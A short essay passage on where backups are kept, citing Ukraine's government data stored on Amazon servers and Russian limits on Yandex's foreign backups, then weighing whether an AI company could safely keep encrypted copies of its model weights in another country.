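The location of the copies matters as much as their number. Ukraine keeps much of its government data on Amazon's servers, out of reach of Russian drones, according to Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026), while Russian law makes it hard for Yandex to keep backups abroad. An AI company could also send copies of its weights to another country. An encrypted backup would be fairly safe there if the company kept the key in its own country. But to run the model abroad, the company would have to trust the host country's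 staff and intelligence services with a working copy.
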